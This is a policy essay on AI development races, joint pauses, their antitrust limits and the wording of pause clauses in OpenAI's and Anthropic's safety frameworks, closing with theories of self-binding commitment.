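*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this competition mathematically. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad to the team as a disaster.

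Suppose that all the teams know one another's abilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower prefers to overtake if

*s* > *d*/*e*

The leader therefore cannot choose more safety than *d*/*e* without losing the race. With a lead (*d*) of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.6. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, it can take every precaution, because the follower would rather lose to a safe AI than win with a dangerous one.

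The paper also finds that adding teams can raise the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell that skipping a few safety precautions will be enough to win.

The model partly supports the replacement argument because a leader that is too cautious gets overtaken. But a leader can use its lead to work on safety and still win, so a leading company cannot use the model to show that it has no room to slow down. The model also assumes a single race with one winner. If several companies share the market for years, a company loses much less by coming second.

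Whether rivals could agree to slow down depends on whether each would rather race or pause if the others paused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual description, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. In an assurance game, each company prefers to pause if the other pauses, and races only because it fears that the other will. The numbers below are what one company gains from each outcome.

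| Game | Company's choice | Other company pauses | Other company races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Pause | 3 | 1 |
| | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game | Pause | 4 | 1 |
| | Race | 3 | 2 |

In the assurance game, a company should pause once it is more than 50% confident that the other will, so trustworthy information may be enough to bring about a pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival has paused, so the agreement will hold only with a penalty or some other change to the payoffs.

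Companies that fear extinction ought to be in an assurance game, since winning a race is worth little if everyone dies. A company that thinks its own model is probably safe may see the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead.

### The case for a verified joint pause

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, the fullest case any developer has made for a joint pause. It described how much of its research the company had handed over to AI. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company warned that this overstates the productivity gain. If models come to design their successors, small faults in today's models might compound with each generation until people lose control.

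Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development or halt it for a time. It said that if there were systems to check compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a pause by one company could start immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

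The wording describes an assurance game, in which Anthropic will stop if it can be sure that the others have stopped. It states an expectation, not a promise, and the conditions are outside Anthropic's control. According to the same report, the incentive to cheat is enormous, since whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. That is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so a joint pause would need penalties as well as inspections.

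On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that these companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

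The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). Pachocki and Amodei signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to an early count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI laboratory, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The letter is good evidence that senior people in rival companies want the option of a joint slowdown. It is weaker evidence of what a typical employee thinks, and no evidence of what the companies would do when faced with the decision.

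Some people thought it asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will probably collapse. The authorities would close such a bridge at once. Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California also wanted more. In September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, without waiting for governments, and to have third parties verify it.

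Verifying a pause is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, as Anthropic points out, and uses chips that have many other purposes. An agreement must also specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have solved comparable problems in arms control, notably in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they took decades to build the necessary equipment and trust.

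In September Amodei proposed starting with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, he is right that inspection alone will not be enough. Evaluators also cannot inspect a company that refuses to admit them or find a secret project in another country.

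If the race model is right, telling every company exactly how far behind it is may encourage the corner-cutting that the pause is supposed to prevent. It would be safer for evaluators to report only whether each company has complied.

### Whether the proposals are self-serving

Critics noticed the timing of Anthropic's report. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company had reportedly filed confidentially only days earlier to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but concludes from this that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself.

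Self-interest helps explain why the proposal is for a joint pause. A pause that everyone joins preserves the leader's advantage, whereas a leader that pauses alone gives it up. But a proposal that benefits its author may still reduce the risk for everyone, so a joint pause should be judged by its terms. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would presumably resist letting an independent body decide what triggers the pause, or letting rivals catch up during it.

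The suspicion is more damaging to the replacement argument itself. The answer depends on whether a company estimates its own risk at 2% and its rival's at 3%, or the reverse, and a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to prefer the first estimate.

### Antitrust limits on an agreement

Companies that agree to pause may break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell their products.

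The risk depends on the design. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has been investigated and defined safety thresholds are met. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low, because there is no agreement.
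- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might well find it illegal *per se*.

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement.

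Safety may not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who weren't the developers' customers. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

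On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The suit shows only that such public statements can lead to litigation, and supporting an essay is far from making a formal agreement to pause.

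Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360 also reported that the Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

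Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The agencies can already give a company their view of a specific plan, although Just Security notes this often takes months. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than one might think from the debate.

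Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires every developer to stop at set thresholds, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Even the plaintiffs in the September suit do not object to the companies asking for regulation. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private agreement, but it gives companies no reason to avoid lobbying for a binding rule, and it hardly restricts a company that decides by itself to hold back.

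### Following the industry's custom

A developer might make the more modest claim that it need not be more careful than its competitors. An American court rejected a similar claim from the owner of two tugs. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed the forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time.

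In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must decide what care requires. By this reasoning, a developer that leaves out a filter against requests for biological weapons cannot excuse itself by showing that its rivals left it out too.

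The case gives less support to a duty to pause training alone for a long time. A radio was cheap, and it protected the barges behind a tug whatever other tugs did. A filter or better security for the weights also makes the developer's own model safer, whatever rivals release. The benefit of a long pause depends much more on whether rivals use the time to overtake the developer.

A short delay to finish a safeguard is more like the radio. Suppose that two more weeks on the filters would cut the risk of the developer's model from 2% to 1%, and that the delay would not change what the rival does. In the version of the worked example where the rival's model is a substitute, the risk from releasing falls from 2% to 1%. In the version where the rival may release either way, it falls from about 4.4% to 3.4%. The developer should take the two weeks in both cases, unless the drawbacks of the delay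 outweigh the reduction in risk.

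## Writing a pause clause

A developer that accepts a duty to hold back has to put it into words before anyone can rely on it. Here is an invented clause:

> If our tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, we will stop training and releasing it until an outside laboratory determines that our filters block 99% of the laboratory's attacks. We may resume sooner only if the government asks us to in writing.

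The clause specifies five things: what triggers the pause, which activity stops, what standard lets it resume, who decides, and what excuses the developer. If a drafter leaves one of them open, the developer will have to decide it later, probably when it has a finished model and a launch date. None of the real clauses is as specific as this one. Some developers have a good reason to be less specific, since a named test or a fixed percentage can go out of date within months.

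The richest texts to compare are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the earlier versions they replaced. OpenAI's Charter, the Seoul promise and the frameworks Meta and Google DeepMind issued in February 2025 show other choices.

| Text | Trigger | What stops | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival nears AGI | Competing with that rival | Left to case-by-case agreement |
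| Anthropic's RSP, versions 1 and 2 | A model reaches a capability level before the safeguards are ready | Training and deployment | Adequate safeguards are in place |
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | A model reaches "high" or "critical" risk, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | Deployment at "high", most development at "critical" | Safeguards bring the risk down one level |
| Seoul promise, 2024 | Safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds | Development or deployment | Safeguards can do so |
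| Meta's framework, 2025 | A model brings a catastrophe closer (high) or uniquely enables one (critical) | Release at high, development at critical | Safeguards lower the risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | General release, and possibly development | A company body accepts the argument for safety |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical capability | Deployment at High, development at Critical | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
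| Anthropic's RSP, version 3.0 | A model could double the pace of AI progress, and rivals are either far behind or careful | Development and deployment | A strong argument for safety, parity with careful rivals, or the loss of Anthropic's lead |

### The trigger

The trigger in OpenAI's Charter was another project's likely success. The Charter suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. The rival also had to be "value-aligned", which no test measures, and a company will rarely conclude that its strongest competitor is both likely to win and safe enough to help. The later clauses depend on the developer's own model, which the developer can at least test.

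A capability trigger can still be impossible to demonstrate. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that a model could be rated "critical" for cybersecurity in two ways, one of which was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Nobody can test a model on all software. In the 2025 version, the model must do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems". This change made the trigger easier to reach and possible to test, although OpenAI did not specify how many systems are enough. OpenAI rated a model Critical on roughly this description in *Path to Astra*.

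Other triggers are too vague. OpenAI classes a model as having High biological capability if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. On the first reading, 100 out of a million people with basic training could make a weapon. The clause could therefore apply early or very late, depending on the reading.

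Some triggers can be measured only after the danger has arrived. In OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is that a model cuts the time between generations of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. At that pace, a company would produce about three new generations in three months, before it could confirm that it should have stopped. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi calls this "way too late". The framework also has an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", so the slow one is only a backstop, but the earlier sign is much harder to define.

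Anthropic has had similar trouble with its trigger for automated research. In February 2026 it set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether that meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic replied that it meant progress. In July it revised the threshold again. If AI tools double the pace of research, but the remaining problems are so much harder that the pace halves again, overall progress is unchanged and the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress may continue without speeding up. The aim is sensible, but somebody must still judge how fast the whole field is moving and how much of that speed comes from AI.

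Since such evidence is seldom conclusive, the burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. A clause can require a pause once the developer has shown that a model is dangerous, or as soon as it can no longer show that the model is safe. Version 2 of the RSP took the stricter approach, requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the finding to "holistic judgment", but in August 2026 the company acted because it could not rule out Critical capability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The stricter rule will sometimes stop a harmless model. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out one of its research thresholds with confidence, so a clause triggered by failure to rule out a threshold may apply much of the time.

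A trigger also works only if the developer tests for it in time. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must test every covered model before deployment, but it tests during development only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. Its promise to halt development therefore depends on those forecasts being accurate. OpenAI's earlier plan avoided this weakness by requiring tests throughout training. In 2023 the company also promised to act on a forecast that a model would become dangerous. The 2025 text keeps this promise for Critical models, and the promise is worth copying because safeguards such as stronger security take time to build.

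Fixed tests and dates also have drawbacks. The first RSP required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic missed one deadline by three days. It concluded that the schedule was making its staff put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality, and extended the interval to six months. It also stopped naming tests in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often. Both changes are defensible, but outsiders could tell that Anthropic was three days late only because the rule set a specific interval. A drafter can keep compliance checkable by fixing the threshold and the deadline in the clause, while letting the developer substitute a better test if it publishes the change before seeing the result.

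### The activity that stops

Restricting only release is the least burdensome option and the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a product is on sale. A clause meant to prevent theft or internal sabotage must also restrict training or internal use. In Meta's 2025 framework, the restricted activity depends on the level of risk. Meta would withhold a high-risk model from release, and would stop developing a critical-risk model that it could not make safe. OpenAI's two frameworks have a similar structure.

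The 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model under certain conditions. It is unclear whether using the model counts as developing it. The heading of another section refers to "internal use and further development", as if they were separate activities. On that reading, OpenAI could stop training a superhuman research agent but continue to use it to design its successor, which is the danger the self-improvement category covers. But a general rule in the same document requires safeguards during development, and a court or a fair-minded reader might well take that rule to cover internal use. The drafter could have avoided the argument by adding "or use" after "development".

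Which models the pause covers can be just as unclear. OpenAI's 2023 framework required mitigations "for that model", so a team could in principle stop training one dangerous model and start another from scratch. A wider clause would cover every model the developer expects to be at least as capable. A company would resist such a clause because one bad test could stop most of its research, but without it the company may be able to evade the pause by renaming the project.

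OpenAI also made an exception in 2023 for "safety-enhancing development". There is good reason for an exception, since a complete halt would prevent staff from repairing the model. But training often makes a model both safer and more useful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions more reliably, and a team under pressure can describe such a run as safety work. A better exception would name the permitted work and limit its scale.

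The pause that followed the attack on Hugging Face offers drafters an example of more exact wording. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An auditor could check that from the computer logs, but nobody could check the Charter's promise to "stop competing", because it might cover research, sales, hiring or all three.

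The choice of verb also matters, because a clause with "may" gives a company permission it already had. Google DeepMind's response to a model with inadequate safeguards "may" include putting development on hold, whereas under the Seoul promise the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

### The standard for resuming

The weakest word in OpenAI's 2025 framework is probably "specified". For each type of Critical capability, OpenAI must halt development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard means describing it, so the rule, taken alone, lets OpenAI resume development once it has written down what protection it would need, even if nobody has built any of it. By comparison, Anthropic described version 2 of its RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented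 adequate safeguards".

| Verb in the clause | What the developer must have before it resumes |
|---|---|
| Specified | A written description of the safeguards |
| Implemented | Working safeguards |
| Verified | Working safeguards that have passed a test |

OpenAI has a partial answer. Its general rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, and describing safeguards in writing does not satisfy that. The halt is an extra restriction for a company that, in April 2025, had not yet worked out a Critical standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when one of its models might already have reached Critical, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, only the general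 rule will still apply.

"Sufficiently minimize" requires making a risk small enough, which is weaker than making it as small as possible. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no number for the acceptable probability. One reader could accept a 1% chance of such harm each year, another could insist on one in a million, and both could say they were applying the rule. OpenAI said the 2025 version had stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The LessWrong critique disagrees because OpenAI lists many possible safeguards and ways to test them but never states how much assurance is enough.

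The 2023 framework was more exact. OpenAI would measure a model's risk on the same scale before and after adding safeguards, so the same tests would trigger a pause and end it. A model that scored "high" could go on sale only if safeguards brought it down to "medium", and one that scored "critical" could continue in development only if they brought it down to "high".

The tests measured the wrong thing. A safeguarded model will usually refuse if testers just ask it for help with a weapon, so it gets a low score, but a determined user can look for a way around the refusal. OpenAI later called the method "flawed" and replaced it with separate assessments of each safeguard. Thezvi sees the new text as a retreat from the old commitments, but concedes that both versions have much the same effect for High models, since OpenAI may release them if the safeguards work. A number makes a clause easier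 to enforce only if it measures the danger. In the invented clause, the outside laboratory attacks the filters, so the percentage measures resistance to attack, though a 1% success rate may still be too high if attackers can try thousands of times.

Anthropic moved in the same direction. The first RSP listed the controls required at each level of danger. Version 2 specified the results those controls had to achieve, and for future dangers version 3 calls for "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". Anthropic found lists "overly rigid". A company could install every item on a list from 2023 and still be vulnerable to an attack method that nobody knew of then. But a list is easier to check than an argument, because people may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic admits that developers' views of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and would like third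 parties to judge the arguments.

In the Seoul promise, companies agreed to stop if safeguards *cannot* keep risks below their thresholds. A developer that has not yet built the safeguards may argue that it could build them, so it does not have to stop. The sensible reading is that it must not go ahead until it has built them, and the wording "unless and until safeguards keep risks below the thresholds" would have ruled out the developer's argument. The companies also set the thresholds themselves, so a company that sets high ones has promised very little.

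### The person who decides

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. That person's powers include "accepting any residual risks". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the risk reports and the plans that follow from them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers create anyway.

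The case for letting managers decide is that they know the model best and can act quickly, but they are also responsible for revenue. Vague words such as "strong" or "sufficient" do less harm when the person applying them does not need the launch, so the vaguer the standard, the more independent the judge should be. OpenAI and Anthropic both let their own executives apply a vague standard. Outside reviewers examine some of Anthropic's reports, but they have 30 days to comment and cannot stop a release.

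A clause should also cover cases in which nobody can decide. OpenAI adopted a good rule for this in August 2026, on a much smaller scale. If its monitoring system issues a highest-priority alert about a model's behavior, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A pause clause for a whole model could also have a clear trigger, a deadline and a default in favor of stopping, with 30 days in place of 30 minutes.

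### The excuse

Most of the excuses in these clauses concern competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards that it requires for that type of capability, but only if it meets three tests:

- It judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
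- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Anyone can check whether OpenAI has made the acknowledgment. The comparison with the rival limits how far OpenAI's standards can fall, but the limit may be low. If OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 attacks and the rival's stop 60, OpenAI could go down to 61 and still be more protective. Whether it may do so would then depend on the test of overall risk, which OpenAI applies to itself. A second model with weak filters adds little danger if attackers can already get everything they want from the rival's, but a lot if the rival's model is less capable or available to fewer people.

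The LessWrong critique expresses distrust of OpenAI but endorses this section, because a company may be more willing to admit that its safeguards are inadequate if it has an official way to do so. This is an advantage over a clause with no exception, which a company under pressure might quietly break.

But OpenAI can also take rivals' conduct into account less conspicuously. When its advisory group makes its ordinary judgment of whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard set by the word "sufficiently", without OpenAI having to acknowledge this publicly or meet either of the other tests. A drafter who attaches conditions to an excuse should make sure they apply wherever the excuse can be used.

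Anthropic's competitor conditions are in Appendix A of RSP version 3. The parts that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, which means those that cross the threshold for automated research. The appendix has three scenarios:

- *Anthropic in the lead.* Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
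- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will delay as needed until its own overall reduction of risk is at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.
- *General upleveling.* Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match for similar or less effort or cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

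Anthropic made the change because a careful developer that pauses alone may leave careless ones to set the pace. Its scenarios follow from that reason, but they leave out the situation that people worry about most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Because of the word "all" in the second scenario, a single careless competitor near the frontier removes the duty to delay. A model that could help make a biological weapon but does not speed up AI research falls outside both scenarios that can require a delay. For that danger, Anthropic separately plans to maintain its existing protections or better ones, whatever its rivals do.

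The two companies' commitments also differ when nobody knows how careful a rival is. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place, because it can relax them only after confirming that a rival is careless. Anthropic may continue, because it takes on a duty to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. It concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

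In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which it described as a clarification. The sentence is still in version 3.4, which Anthropic listed as its current policy in December 2026. It makes clear that the policy allows other pauses, but a company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it without breaking that commitment.

Anthropic's earlier RSPs seem closer to an unconditional promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes them as including a commitment to pause. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Google DeepMind likewise said that whether it adopted some measures would depend on what other developers did.

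A pause clause that does not mention competitors should be read as applying even when they do not pause. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quotes an older description of if-then commitments, in which a developer will delay "if needed" until safeguards are ready. The participant thinks it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for when rivals do not delay. The participant is right, because people relying on a promise cannot see an exception that the developer kept to itself. A developer that wants this exception should write it into the clause, with conditions as strict as OpenAI's three tests.

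### One model under two clauses

A hypothetical model called Heron outperforms the best human research scientists, and a company that used it fully would double the overall pace of AI progress. That makes it Critical for self-improvement under OpenAI's 2025 framework and "highly capable" under Anthropic's RSP. Its developer has not worked out what safeguards such a model needs and has no strong argument that it is safe. A rival with weak safeguards will have a similar model in three months.

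Under OpenAI's clause, Heron's developer must halt further development because it has not specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It can't use the competitor exception, since the rival has not yet built its model.

Under Anthropic's clause, the developer does not have to stop, because it is not safely in the lead (a competitor will soon have such a model) and not all of its close competitors have strong safety measures. It would have to explain its reasons in a risk report, and get its board and trust to approve the report if the competitor's conduct played a major role in the decision. But it could continue training Heron in the meantime.

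Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| Change to the story | OpenAI's 2025 clause | Anthropic's version 3 clause |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stop | No duty to stop |
| No rival is close | Stop | Stop while the lead lasts |
| The only close rival has strong safeguards | Stop | Stop until Heron's are as good |
| The careless rival has already released its model | Stop, but the safeguards needed to resume may be lower if all three tests are met | No duty to stop |
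| The developer has described adequate safeguards but not built them | The specific halt ends, and the general rule applies | No duty to stop |

In the last case, the outcome depends entirely on whether the developer's chief executive thinks Heron's existing safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's clause, as written, is stricter in most of these cases, but its advantage is smallest when a company would most want to resume.

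### A checklist of faults

A drafter can use this list before publishing a clause, and an outsider can use it to judge one:

- **No test can settle the trigger.** A model's effect on "all software" is an example. Name a sample of systems, a number or a percentage.
- **Nobody has to run the test in time.** A promise to halt development needs tests during development, at intervals fixed in advance.
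- **The proof comes too late.** If a danger takes months to confirm, the clause should apply as soon as the developer forecasts it.
- **Doubt counts in favor of continuing.** Prefer "cannot rule out" to "has shown", and state what happens if the evidence is still unclear at the deadline.
- **The dangerous activity continues under another name.** Check internal use, successor models and work described as safety research.
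- **A document is enough to end the pause.** Replace "specified" or "planned" with "built and tested".
- **Only the author can judge the standard.** "Sufficient" and "strong" need either a number or an independent judge.
- **One careless rival cancels the promise.** If a competitor condition is necessary, make the developer prove that it applies, limit how far safeguards can fall, and require a public notice.
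- **The excuse has a second entrance.** Look for rivals' conduct in the definition of acceptable risk as well as in the section on competitors.
- **The promise is only a permission.** Delete "may", "would consider" and "as appropriate", and see whether the developer still has to do anything.

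## Deciding when a promise may be changed

Even a sound pause clause does little good if the developer can rewrite it the week before it would apply. A ban on all changes would be no better, because rules written for earlier models may not suit later ones. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, its models could do little more than chat, but by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. People who rely on a safety policy therefore need a way to tell a revision that corrects a mistake from one that lets the developer escape an obligation.

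### Why people bind their later selves

The political theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) bases its account of self-binding on a story from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he asks them to let him go. He knows he will want to be released when he hears the song, and he does not trust that wish. The plan works because other people control the ropes and have orders to ignore him.

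In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster was more doubtful about applying the story to groups. He pointed out that people who write a constitution are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. Similarly, executives who adopt a company's safety policy may want to restrain colleagues, investors or their own successors, who never agreed to it and may have good reasons to disagree.

Binding oneself can also influence other people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a buyer haggling over a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller can no longer talk him into a higher price. The buyer gains by giving up a choice, provided the seller knows about the bet and the buyer can't cancel it. A commitment to pause might similarly persuade rivals to be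 more careful, but it gives a company no leverage over a rival that would welcome the pause.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a related problem in government policy. In one example from their paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defenses there. But once people have built houses, the best policy is to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway. The plan is time-inconsistent, meaning the government will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

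A promise to pause can have the same weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the promise is worth 10 to a company because it attracts staff and reassures officials, but only if people believe it. When the dangerous model arrives, pausing will cost the company 8 in lost sales, and it values the extra safety at 3.

| What happens | Company's total |
|---|---|
| It makes no promise and does not pause | 0 |
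| People believe its promise, and it pauses | 10 − 8 + 3 = 5 |
| People believe its promise, and it does not pause | 10 |
| People foresee that it will not pause | 0 |

By the time the model arrives, the company has already benefited from the promise. It would now lose 8 and gain 3 by keeping the promise, so it breaks it. Anyone who can predict this will not believe the promise, so the company ends up with 0 instead of 5. It would do better if it stood to lose more than 5 by breaking the promise, because people would then have reason to believe it.

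A company's wish to revise a promise is therefore weak evidence that the promise was a mistake. The company in the example would want to drop its promise when the promise fell due, even if it had learned nothing since making it. But companies do learn, and some promises turn out badly. A reason for revision is more convincing if it depends on something the company could not have foreseen when it made the promise.

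### What a promise adds

Someone who privately resolves to stop smoking and then fails has wronged nobody, but his daughter has a complaint if he promised her. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains the difference by the expectations that people create in others. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he sets out three duties, which become more demanding:

- **Due care.** People must take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, if the others could lose a lot by relying on them.
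- **Loss prevention.** A person who has created such an expectation, deliberately or by negligence, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough.
- **Fidelity.** A person who has deliberately given someone an assurance that they wanted, where both sides understand this, must do what he said unless they release him or he has a special justification. A warning is not enough.

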